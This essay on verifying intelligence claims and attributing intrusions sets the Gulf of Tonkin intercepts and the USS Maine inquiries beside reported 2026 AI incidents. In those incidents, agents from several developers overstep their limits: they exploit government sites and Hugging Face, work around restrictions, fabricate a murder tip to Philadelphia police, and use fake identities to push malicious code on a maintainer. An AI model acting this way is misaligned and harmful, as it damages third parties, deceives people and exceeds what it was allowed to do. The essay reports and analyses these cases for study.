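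Hanyok answered in the same journal in late 2006, and the agency released that article in 2015. He showed that, in the Senate transcript, Senator Stuart Symington spoke the words that Giles attributed to McNamara, and McNamara only agreed. The chronology came from an August 1964 memo proposing a joint review to the heads of two intelligence agencies. The missing papers were numbered reports and their attachments, which the agency normally kept, and nothing else in that series had disappeared.

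Hanyok's argument about the strike is the stronger one. The telephone calls made that day show that the two speakers doubted the attack until they had the translation. McNamara told the senators four years later that he would have reached the same conclusion without the intercepts, but he was defending his own decision. The selective chronology is also hard to explain away, whoever its readers were.

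Giles is partly right. A warning to a ship's captain can be worth sending on thin evidence, because a false alarm does little harm. Phu Bai's mistake did damage when people in Washington treated the warning as proof. The 90 percent figure describes an October document, so it cannot show what McNamara lacked on the afternoon of 4 August. Field stations did not send in many of their translations until days later. But San Miguel's version, with "comrades", reached Washington in time, and Hanyok himself says it was part of the reason for doubt. Some of the contrary evidence was therefore available before the strike. The claim that the agency kept the full story from decision-makers is much stronger for the following weeks than for the day itself.

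### How to check such a report

The original text could have quickly settled whether the phrase meant comrades or ships. The Vietnamese for comrade is *dong chi* and for boat is *tau*, and nobody who looked at the original would have confused them. But Johnson recalled experts telling him that the phrase could mean either. An official who receives a summary should ask for the original record and when it was made. If the wording matters, a second person should interpret it without seeing the first version.

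He should also ask for evidence that the event did not happen. On 6 August the agency sent the intercept team on the *Maddox* an urgent request for everything that "provides proof" of the attack. The team replied within five hours that it had nothing. It was then early on 7 August in Washington, and Congress voted later that day. If the agency had asked two days earlier for any evidence against an attack, it would have received the towing reports.

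Several pieces of evidence can come from the same source. When McNamara and the Joint Chiefs met on the afternoon of 4 August, they listed five reasons to believe the attack had happened. Two were lights that sailors thought they had seen. Two more, the shots at American planes and the loss of two boats, came from the same translation. The fifth was Admiral Sharp's judgment that the attack was real, which he reached after reading that translation. Tracing each reason to its source would have shown that the only underlying evidence was the translation and the reported lights.

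Finally, doubts about a report and corrections to it should be sent at the same priority as the report itself, and to everyone who received it. Phu Bai sent its warning at the highest priority. San Miguel gave its reading of the same message a priority two levels lower, so it went out two hours after the shooting had stopped. Herrick's doubts did reach Washington in time, but officials there took them as a reason to look for confirmation, and stopped looking when they found some.

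### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, told a hearing of the Senate Banking Committee that an AI model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He meant Anthropic's Mythos model (Fable 5 is a more limited version of it). He said General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, had told him this.

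The claim changed as it spread. Lenta.ru's *Нейросеть взломала засекреченные данные Агентства национальной безопасности США* (2026), a Russian news story of 21 June, cited The Economist's quotation of Warner but said the systems belonged to the National Security Agency, although Warner had said "our". TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* repeated this, and its headline suggested that the break-in "would explain the ban", meaning the export controls of 12 June. Warner spoke the day before that order, but the timing alone does not connect his statement to it. The concern officials raised with Anthropic was a jailbreak of Fable 5.

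A partial correction came on 23 June, twelve days after the hearing. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had been testing Mythos together, under a company program for finding flaws in important software (WGAU, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The agency and Anthropic declined to comment.

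A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker might use. Breaking in means using it successfully, which may take much longer or prove impossible if other defenses hold. The official's account therefore supports part of what Warner said and undercuts the rest:

| Warner's claim | What the official's account adds |
|---|---|
| Mythos was the tool | Confirmed; it was a joint test |
| It "broke into" systems | Corrected to finding vulnerabilities; the official did not say whether it ever exploited them |
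| "Almost all" classified systems | Unanswered; the official spoke only of highly sensitive and secure systems, without a number |
| "In hours" | Confirmed for finding some vulnerabilities, not for breaking in |

An account of finding a flaw may have become an account of breaking in somewhere between the test and the hearing, much as "comrades" became "ships" in the Gulf of Tonkin reporting. The change could have happened when Rudd briefed Warner or when Warner summarized the briefing. Warner may also have been right, and the official may have been understating what happened. A single anonymous source cannot settle that, particularly one who may work for the government whose systems had the flaws.

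News stories add little to the evidence because most are based on Warner's one sentence. Euronews' *Anthropic AI cracked classified US systems within hours, officials say* (2026) came out the morning after the correction. The headline on the page said Mythos had "found flaws", but the headline for social media still said "cracked". Both attributed the claim to "officials", in the plural.

The test records would answer most of the remaining questions. They should show how many systems the testers tried and on how many Mythos found nothing. A request for successes alone would miss those failures, which are evidence against the claim. The records should also show what the testers gave the model at the start, because finding a flaw from inside a network, with a password and the software's source code, is much easier than getting in from outside. Finally, they should show how much people helped,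 how serious the flaws were, and whether anyone used them to gain access.

The test may now be harder to repeat. The day after the official spoke, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that new restrictions had ended access to the model for some of the agency's own staff. The agency has since become a more important source of such claims. By late August it had a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing AI models, though its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Outsiders cannot inspect tests on classified systems, but members of the congressional intelligence committees can ask for the records in private and could then publish at least the number of systems that Mythos entered.

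## Was it an accident or an attack? The USS Maine

Five inquiries between 1898 and 1998 gave conflicting answers about what blew up the *Maine*, and historians and engineers still disagree.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battleship Maine*, more than five tons of powder charges ignited at 21:40 on 15 February 1898 and destroyed the front third of the ship. Most of the enlisted men were sleeping or resting there. The officers had their quarters near the stern, and 18 of the 20 survived. Spanish officials helped to rescue the crew. Captain Charles Sigsbee, the ship's commander, ended his first telegram to Washington with "Public opinion should be suspended until further report."

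### A mine or a coal fire

Almost everyone agrees that the forward magazines, the rooms that held the ship's ammunition and gunpowder, blew up. The dispute is over what set them off. One possibility is that a mine exploded under the hull, broke through the bottom and detonated a magazine.

The other main possibility is a fire in the coal bunker beside the magazine for the six-inch guns. Freshly broken coal reacts with air and gives off heat, and if the heat cannot escape, the reaction speeds up until the coal burns. The *Maine* carried bituminous coal, which catches fire this way more easily than anthracite, and the ship had spent months in warm, damp places. Only a thin steel wall separated the coal from the ammunition. Fisher (2009) notes in *Destruction of the Maine (1898)* that a board had warned the Secretary of the Navy about this danger on 27 January, less than three weeks before the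 explosion.

In both explanations the ship's magazines exploded, so most of the damage would look the same. Only traces of the smaller event that set off the magazines could distinguish the two, and the larger explosion destroyed many of those traces. The investigators described the damage by frame, or hull rib, counting from the bow.

| Inquiry | Who conducted it | What they could examine | Finding |
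|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish inquiry, 1898 | Two naval officers, Del Peral and De Salas | Witnesses and the harbor, but not the wreck | A coal fire inside the ship |
| Sampson court, 1898 | Captains William Sampson and French Chadwick and Lieutenant Commander William Potter, with Lieutenant Commander Adolph Marix as legal officer | Survivors' testimony and divers' reports on the sunken wreck | A mine at about frame 18 |
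| Vreeland board, 1911 | Rear Admiral Charles Vreeland and a board that included engineers | The exposed wreck, after engineers had pumped the water out around it | A mine farther back, between frames 28 and 31 |
| Rickover study, 1974–76 | Historians, with the engineers Ib Hansen and Robert Price | Photographs from 1911, official records and archives | An explosion inside the ship, most likely from a coal fire |
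| National Geographic study, 1998 | Advanced Marine Enterprises, an engineering firm | Computer models based on the earlier evidence | Either cause possible, with a mine somewhat favored |

### The two inquiries of 1898

Spain proposed a joint investigation. The United States declined and set up its own naval court, so the two countries investigated separately in the same harbor.

The Spanish officers looked for signs that a mine should have left. Someone firing a mine electrically from the shore would have needed a cable, and nobody had found one. A contact mine goes off when a ship touches it, but *Remember the Maine! To Hell with Spain!* (Cox, 2018) reports that the water had been dead calm. These points were sensible but not conclusive. A cable could have sunk into the mud, and McSherry replies in *Why Did the Battleship Maine Sink?* that the ship was moving at anchor that day, which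 could have been enough to set off a contact mine. Spain also had an obvious interest in finding an accident. The American press ignored the Spanish report.

The American court began work in Havana on 21 February. The Navy had first chosen only officers junior to Sigsbee, whose conduct the court might have to judge, but it then put the more senior Sampson in charge. All the members were line officers, from the branch that commands ships, and they took little advice from engineers. Their divers had poor equipment, and the threat of war rushed the investigation.

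Witnesses had heard two explosions in quick succession, which would fit a mine exploding and then a magazine. The naval court of inquiry gave the most weight to the damage to the keel, the beam that runs along the bottom of a ship. At frame 18 the keel had bent into an upside-down V, and a piece of bottom plating, still attached to the ship, stood four feet above the water. The court thought a mine below the ship was the best explanation.

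On 21 March the members of the court of inquiry announced that they had unanimously concluded that only a mine could have caused the explosion. They rejected a coal fire partly because the *Maine* had never had one. That is weak evidence, because a ship with no earlier fires can still be destroyed by one. They also did not mention the fires on other American ships. One historian has counted 13 ships that had such fires between 1895 and 1898. The members knew about the danger, and Cox points out that some had dealt with bunker fires themselves.

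Two of the Navy's own specialists disagreed with the mine theory. Philip Alger, its leading expert on guns and explosives, told the Washington *Evening Star* within days that the damage seemed to come from a magazine explosion, and he publicly argued that a coal fire had caused it. George Melville, the chief engineer, also suspected the magazine, but nobody asked for his views. Alger spoke before the divers had finished, so his opinion was provisional too. Still, the court needed to answer him, and some officials treated the question as one of loyalty. Theodore Roosevelt, then Assistant Secretary of the Navy, complained that people who suggested an accident were taking "the Spanish side" (Fahey, 2023, *Why did the USS Maine explode?*).

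### How the mine became a Spanish mine

The court added that it had been "unable to obtain evidence fixing the responsibility" on anyone. If there was a mine, the Spanish government could have laid it, or Spanish officers loyal to General Valeriano Weyler, whom Madrid had recalled from Cuba after his brutal campaign against the rebels. The rebels could also have laid it, since they wanted the United States to enter the war on their side.

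The Spanish government had little to gain from sinking the Maine. It was short of money, and in a war over Cuba its supplies would have to cross the Atlantic, while American ships had about ninety miles to go. Its correspondence showed that it feared being blamed. McSherry suspects the rebels, who had explosives and had used mines against small Spanish vessels. He notes that the crew paid little attention to the Cuban boats around the ship, but he has no direct evidence. Fahey writes that no credible evidence against any group has emerged in 125 years.

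Parts of the press had named a culprit long before the court reported. On 17 February, four days before the court started work, William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* announced that an "Enemy's Infernal Machine" had split the ship in two. It printed a drawing of a mine under the hull, with wires running to a Spanish fort. Many Americans were still willing to believe then that the explosion was an accident. The Naval History and Heritage Command dates the overwhelming demand for action to the court's finding a month later. People who suspected Spain took the finding as proof of its guilt, because the harbor was Spanish and they did not ask who else could have laid a mine there.

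President William McKinley was more careful in his message to Congress on 11 April. He said the court had not assigned responsibility, which "remains to be fixed." He also reported that Spain had offered to let impartial experts settle the disagreement between the two inquiries and had promised to accept their decision. He had not replied. Besides giving wider reasons for intervening in Cuba, he argued that the explosion, whoever had caused it, proved that Spain could not protect a visiting ship.

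On 20 April Congress passed a joint resolution demanding that Spain withdraw from Cuba. It described "abhorrent conditions" on the island as "culminating, as they have, in the destruction of a United States battle ship". Congress did not explicitly accuse Spain of laying a mine, but it blamed the explosion on conditions in Cuba, assuming that it was not an accident on board. The main support for that assumption was the court's finding.

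### What later investigators made of the wreck

By 1911 Army engineers had built a cofferdam, a watertight wall, around the wreck and pumped out the water, so Vreeland's board could examine the hull directly and take detailed photographs. The board also blamed a mine, but concluded that it had exploded beneath the reserve six-inch magazine, where a piece of the bottom known as Section 1 had folded inward and back.

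The sources disagree about how the board explained the bent keel. Fisher writes that it still thought a mine had produced the upside-down V, while Cox writes that it attributed the bend to the magazine explosion. Cox's account better explains why the board placed the mine in a different location. If he is right, the board rejected the main evidence for the 1898 conclusion but kept the conclusion, so the agreement between the two inquiries is weaker support for a mine than it appears. The Navy then towed the hulk out to sea and sank it, so later investigators had to rely on the photographs and records.

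Admiral Hyman Rickover took up the question in 1974. He encouraged his researchers to ask Spain for its records and to find out what the French and British navies knew about shipboard explosions. Hansen and Price, who had years of experience with damage from underwater explosions, studied the photographs. Their *1975 Report on the Sinking of the USS Maine* made the engineering case for an explosion inside the ship.

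They thought the magazine explosion had left the front of the ship attached to the rest only by the keel. As the front buckled and twisted, it bent the keel upward. Ships damaged in the Second World War had shown similar bends. A mine powerful enough to bend the keel from below should have left blast marks on it and lifted the ship out of the water, but the keel had none and no witness saw the ship rise.

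The damage to Section 1 also did not look like the work of a mine. If a mine had pushed the section inward, the magazine explosion a moment later should have flattened it against the outer hull. Instead it was folded over and had scars only on the inside. Water rushing into the sinking ship, together with the ship's weight, could have folded it.

Rickover's team concluded that the explosion was "without a doubt" internal. Their case for a coal fire was weaker because they had no direct evidence of one. The objections McSherry lists are that the coal had been in the bunker too long and was the wrong type, that the heat alarms did not sound, and that men in contact with the bunker's steel walls noticed nothing. He adds that the team had no expert on bunker fires, while the *Maine* had one aboard, Lieutenant Commander Richard Wainwright. Cox also mentions an analysis that found coal from the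 same source behaved much like anthracite.

Some of these objections have answers. A fire deep in the coal could smolder without warming the air near an alarm. A crewman inspected the bunker early in the morning and found nothing unusual, but nobody looked again before the explosion, almost 12 hours later by Fahey's count. The objection about the type of coal is harder to answer.

Past cases do not settle the matter either. McSherry says no warship in any navy ever blew up because a bunker fire reached its ammunition, but Cox says other navies had lost ships this way. On the other side, Fahey cites the historian Dana Wegner, who found only one case in the American Civil War and the two world wars in which a mine or torpedo might have detonated a ship's magazine. That count can hold only for American ships, since the British battleship *Barham* blew up after torpedoes hit it in 1941.

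The 1998 study commissioned by the National Geographic Society used a computer to test both explanations. It found that a bunker fire could have heated the nearest canister of gunpowder to more than 645 degrees Fahrenheit within four hours, enough to ignite it. A simple mine, made from a wooden keg holding 100 pounds of black powder, could also have sunk the ship, but only if it had been placed perfectly, which would have required luck as well as skill.

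The firm leaned toward a mine because it thought that a magazine explosion alone would have blown Section 1 outward, and that a mine better explained a hollow in the harbor floor beneath the ship. It called these findings "not definitive", and some of its own analysts and the experts who had worked with Rickover rejected them. The engineers had to assume the temperature of the bunker, how the crew had stored the powder, and that any fire was burning close to the wall, so their model could show that a cause was possible but not that it happened.

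Fahey is certain that the explosion was internal. Cox, who directed the Naval History and Heritage Command when he wrote, thinks so too but doubts that anyone will ever know the cause. The marks on the plates make an internal explosion more likely, though a mine remains possible. If the explosion was internal, the best guess is that a coal fire started it.

### How to look for a cause

Investigators should list the plausible causes, and what each would leave behind, before they examine the wreckage. A mine might leave a cable or blast marks on the outside of the hull, while a coal fire might leave scorched steel around the bunker. They should look for evidence that only one of the causes would produce. The upside-down V seemed decisive in 1898 because the court had not worked out what a magazine explosion would do to the keel of a sinking ship.

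Investigators should also question experts who disagree, and publish the disagreement with the finding. Rickover's study described a "natural tendency" in 1898 to look for causes that did not reflect badly on the Navy. A coal fire would have raised questions about the ship's design and its captain's care, while a mine would not. But an investigator could have found experts willing to consider an accident within the Navy itself, including Alger and Melville.

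A finding about the cause should be separate from any finding about blame. The court did separate them, but others later combined the two. An official who passes on such a finding should state what remains unknown in the same sentence, for example, "The court believes that a mine sank the ship, and it does not know who laid it."

Finally, investigators should state what would change their minds. Sampson's court could have written that it would reconsider if someone showed that a magazine explosion could bend a keel upward. Congress would then have known before voting that the conclusion depended largely on one piece of bent metal, and Alger would have known what he had to show.

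### AI agents on American government websites

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. The headlines differed widely. DiMolfetta's *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (2026) was cautious. CNA's *OpenAI's models accessed US government websites* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the models had accessed publicly available information. Moon's *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (2026) used the strongest words.

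"Infiltrated" was thus a journalist's word. By contrast, less than two weeks earlier, President Donald Trump had publicly dismissed warnings that AI could destroy humanity as a "HOAX", according to Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies* (2026). Raw Story also summarized a New York Times report that the agents had "tampered with" three agencies' websites. Huamani and Burke's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), for the Associated Press, gives the fullest account of what each party said and includes findings from Transluce, a research lab that investigated independently.

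| Website | What the agents reportedly did | Who reported it | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Read public information on two sites and posted public data on a forum | OpenAI and the New York Times | Little; OpenAI found no access to accounts or private data |
| Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department | Downloaded data with login details they had found online | The New York Times; OpenAI confirmed the episode | Whether this counts as a breach, which OpenAI denies |
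| Education Department's civil rights office | Tried to break in and failed | Transluce; the department found no effect on its systems | Whether the agents were OpenAI's |
| Justice and Commerce Departments and five states | Used sites in unintended ways, sometimes against their rules | Transluce | Who ran some of the agents |

"Infiltrated" fits this evidence badly. The attempt on the Education Department failed, and the agents that visited the SEC's sites read only public information. The Census case comes closest to infiltration, but the milder headlines about it were also misleading. The phrase "publicly available information" omits the login details, and OpenAI's statement that it had found no use of credentials covered only the SEC. By 28 September, DiMolfetta's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026) had provided a more accurate headline,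 which distinguished what the agents had done from what they had only attempted.

A large number of reported incidents can mislead in the same way. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the number of cases under investigation was fueling new calls for government action. Investigators still had to check those cases, and OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed so far involved agents looking up public information for routine research.

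An investigator would start with several possible causes for the agents' behavior. A person may have told them to do it, or they may have worked around an obstacle during an ordinary task. Someone may have connected a test to the internet by mistake. A model may have treated a real website as part of a simulation. The agents may also have belonged to another company. Their instructions would help test the first two explanations, and the network settings would show whether a test was supposed to be online, but it is harder to establish whether a model treated a real website as simulated.

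Anthropic tried to establish it in a separate set of incidents. In July it disclosed that several of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That explains how the models could reach real systems but not why they attacked them. They might have mistaken those systems for part of the exercise.

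In September Anthropic described an experiment on this question, in which researchers edited the transcript of an incident to make it clearer that the model, Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The experiment has limits, because Anthropic was investigating its own product and the model may have found the edited transcript unconvincing. But Anthropic published the transcript so that others could analyze it, much as Hansen and Price could challenge the Vreeland board's conclusion only because the board had left its photographs.

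### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October Anthropic reported more incidents, some of them on websites run by federal, state and local agencies. The models had submitted forms they should not have, worked around restrictions on public data and, in some cases, exploited basic software flaws. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) noted that the company withheld the organizations' names because some had asked it to. Anthropic said it had notified every agency involved, but outsiders could check only the cases where the agency was publicly known.

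The Philadelphia police were one such agency. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, filled in a form on a website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall someone who matched a description. It left the name and contact fields blank. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later.

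The police then found the message in the website's records. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that it had gone into spam and that nobody had forwarded it to them. The incident is well established because the developer and the recipient each had a record of it. The police could not have worked out the cause from their own record, since a confused witness or a hoaxer could just as easily have sent an anonymous message like this.

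Anthropic attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task, instead of stopping. This explanation fits the tip poorly. The researchers had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and sending a tip is an obvious task on a page with a tip form. The design of the test may therefore explain more than any tendency to get around restrictions, though a better-behaved model would not have invented a witness in a murder case.

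The two explanations call for different remedies, and Anthropic adopted both kinds. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing Claude's training. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by repeating the test on copies of the pages, with an added instruction not to submit anything. If the model stopped submitting forms, the original instructions were probably the main cause. If it continued, the problem would lie mostly in the model.

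The attempt on the Education Department's website is harder to check. The department found no effect on its systems, which would be true whether an attempt had failed or never happened. Transluce could say only that the agents appeared to come from OpenAI. OpenAI could compare the times and targets in Transluce's data with its own logs. A match would confirm both the attempt and its source. If there was no match and the logs were complete, the agents probably belonged to someone else.

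## Who was responsible? Attribution and the Hugging Face intrusion

Attribution means finding out who is responsible for an event. After a computer intrusion, investigators first identify the machine that carried it out, which in an AI case means the agent and the model behind it. They then look for the people who ran the agent, and finally ask whether a state directed those people. A government that wants to retaliate against another state needs all three answers. There is usually less evidence at each step, as in the water pump example, where the logs showed only which model was used.

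A British incident shows how identifying the models behind an attack can lead to blaming the wrong party. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, wrote in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. A maintainer who identified them correctly might have blamed the two American companies, although the institute operating the agents was part of a British ministry.

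### When a private act counts as a state's

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the test for the last step in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Courts and governments widely accept the articles' main rules on attribution as customary law, although the articles are not a treaty.

Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's own organs, such as a ministry, an army or an intelligence service, counts as an act of the state. Article 7 applies this rule even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they are acting in their official role. Under Article 8, the conduct of private people or groups counts as the state's if they were in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control, when they carried it out.

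Under these rules, Spain would have been responsible for the sinking of the *Maine* in Havana in 1898 if Spanish officers loyal to General Weyler had used their official position to mine it, even without orders from Madrid. Spain would not have been responsible for a mine laid by Cuban rebels.

Lawyers disagree about how much control Article 8 requires. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because nobody had shown that it had "effective control" of the operations in question. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test in 1999, "overall control" of an organized group, but the International Court of Justice kept to its own test in 2007. Under the stricter test,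 a government that pays a hacking group and lets it choose its own targets may not be responsible for a particular intrusion. The government may still have broken its duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state, but that accusation requires separate evidence.

A state can also become responsible for an act by later adopting it as its own, as Iran did after students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979.

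These rules are hard to apply to AI agents. The AI Security Institute is part of a ministry, so Article 4 would probably attribute its agents' conduct to the United Kingdom, although nobody at the institute wanted that conduct. Attribution alone would not make the conduct unlawful, and the articles have no specific provision for software that does something its operators never intended. OpenAI is a private company, so if its agents broke into a foreign firm during a test, the intrusion would count as an American act only if the US government had directed or controlled what the company did, or later adopted it as its own.

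### Two false trails

In February 1998 someone broke into unclassified US military computers, many of them at Air Force bases. The United States was then preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq in a dispute over weapons inspections. Some of the intrusions came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the American deployment. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, called it the most organized and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen.

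The investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise, led to two 16-year-olds in northern California. FBI agents searched their homes on 25 February, about three weeks after the first intrusions. An Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum, had been coaching them.

The facts behind the suspicion were true, but they were weak evidence. The intruders did choose military computers at a tense moment, but military computers attract hackers at any time, and these had a known flaw their owners had not fixed. The address in the Emirates identified only one computer in a chain, which investigators had to follow back through each provider to find the intruders. The crisis with Iraq made an Iraqi attack seem more likely and a mistake more dangerous.

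The 2018 case was worse, because the intruders planted evidence. On 9 February, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a program now called Olympic Destroyer disabled the organizers' computers. The official website went down, and some spectators could not print their tickets. Researchers soon found similarities between the program and the work of hackers for several governments, including North Korea's and China's.

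The best clue pointed to North Korea. A program file can contain a hidden record of the tools used to build it, and the record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then compared the record with the rest of the file. It described older tools than those that had produced the code, so someone had copied it from the North Korean program. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, with this attack and several others. Russia denied involvement. If the charges are right, Olympic Destroyer was an act of the Russian state under Article 4.

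Investigators should therefore ask how hard each clue would have been to fake. In an AI case, many of the obvious clues are easy to fake. An attacker can tell an agent to write its notes in Chinese or Russian, or choose a model because of the country it comes from. Payment records and the developer's logs of an account over several months are harder to fake.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, day by day

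The July 2026 intrusion was first treated as an attack by an unknown party. Eight days after the activity stopped, an American company admitted responsibility.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened | What a government could have known about the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 | OpenAI's agents prepare and carry out the intrusion, and Hugging Face stops it | Nothing reliable |
| 16 | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure | That an AI agent did it; the model and operator were unknown |
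| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | Nothing new |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd behavior in a test | Nothing new; OpenAI had not connected the two events |
| 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find a match | That the agents were probably OpenAI's, if either company had told it |
| 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | That OpenAI ran the agents, by its own admission |

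Hugging Face said in a later timeline, which Schneier quotes, that it had recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July (GMT). The agents spent the first part of this period on other companies' systems. Both companies date the break-in at Hugging Face itself to 11–13 July.

In its disclosure, Hugging Face said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It thought the agents were running on software built for security research. It suggested that the model might be a commercial one that someone had jailbroken or an "open-weight" one, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Both guesses were reasonable but wrong. The models belonged to a developer that was testing them with reduced safeguards. An investigator who considered only those two possibilities would have looked only for a malicious user and never asked developers about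 their own tests.

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face the next day. It had read about the intrusion and, as a customer, wanted to know whether its data was safe. Neither company knew at the time that OpenAI's agents had broken in.

The alert of 19 July seemed to come from a separate problem. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials on 20 July among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder had taken them. It also told OpenAI that it had come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation.

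This was good evidence because it came from two sets of records that different companies had kept for different reasons. Either set would have been weaker alone. An intruder might have stolen or copied the name of an OpenAI server, much as someone copied the North Korean record in 2018. OpenAI did not say when Hugging Face had found that name. If Hugging Face already had it on 16 July, asking OpenAI directly might have solved the case several days earlier.

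OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its own models had carried out the intrusion during a test. A company has little reason to confess to a break-in it did not commit, so this admission is easy to believe. Other parts of the statement needed more scrutiny. OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity, but did not say when.

The timing reflected less well on OpenAI. Paganini's *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI staff had found the evidence only on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and someone had alerted the FBI. OpenAI replied that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not name them. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI gave much the same order of events and conceded that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner.

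The companies' first descriptions of the intrusion also differed. Hugging Face had described a malicious dataset, while OpenAI wrote of stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* called these materially different paths. A careful reader on 21 July could have wondered whether OpenAI was admitting to a different intrusion. The technical report showed that the agents had used exposed credentials and malicious datasets at different stages of the same operation.

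The starting date stayed uncertain for longer. In September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported researchers' finding that, as early as May, OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and looked for flaws in the site. In August, OpenAI had described some use of those accounts and said it had no evidence of a link to the July intrusion. An official who asked in August how long the attack had lasted would have received an incomplete answer, even though the operator was known.

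Everyone accepts that the agents were OpenAI's, but there is still disagreement about how much blame the company deserves. OpenAI said the models' actions were unintended, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that got out of its author's control in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers. Its author, a graduate student, became the first person convicted by a jury under that law.

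### If the model had been Chinese

We can use these dates to test Schneier's hypothetical, in which a Chinese company's model attacks Hugging Face. If the logs had identified a Chinese model on 16 July but not its operator, that would have been poor evidence of a Chinese attack, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. Schneier (2026) wrote in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that many models could have done the same thing, and that nothing can stop someone from using Kimi K3, a free Chinese model, for an attack.

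Hugging Face was running a Chinese model on its own computers that week. Its staff had tried to analyze the intruder's log with American commercial models, but safeguards blocked the work, so the staff used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported the choice before anyone outside the two companies knew who the intruder was. A hurried official could have truthfully written that a Chinese model had been active in Hugging Face's systems during the incident.

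Schneier had a harder case in mind, in which the company behind the attack was also Chinese. If that company had done exactly what OpenAI did, and announced after five days that its models had left a test by accident, the intrusion would not have been China's act under Article 8 unless the state had directed or controlled it. But American officials would have had little reason to believe the company, because they could not have compelled it to produce its logs and would have suspected the Chinese government of shaping its statement. An admission like the one that ended the uncertainty in July might therefore have increased it.

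For that reason Schneier is probably right that there would have been a crisis. The official response to the real incident was mild by comparison. The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026) in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI to request a briefing. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the government order powerful models shut down, citing the intrusion as an example. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that their draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything, so the incident cannot have been the original reason for the bill.

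The comparison has limits. An American owner does not guarantee a mild response, since Washington had treated another American company much more harshly in June, when it restricted Anthropic's models over a reported jailbreak. The victim in July was also an American company, and it forgave the intruder within days.

Chinese state-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags such as "OpenAI lost control of its model", ChinaTalk reported, but the science ministry's newspaper gave a sober account and noted that no human had told the agents to attack. ChinaTalk cautioned that Beijing had not necessarily ordered the nationalist framing, since patriotic stories attract an audience. The intrusion had no Chinese victim, so these reactions are weak evidence of what China would do if an American model broke into a Chinese company.

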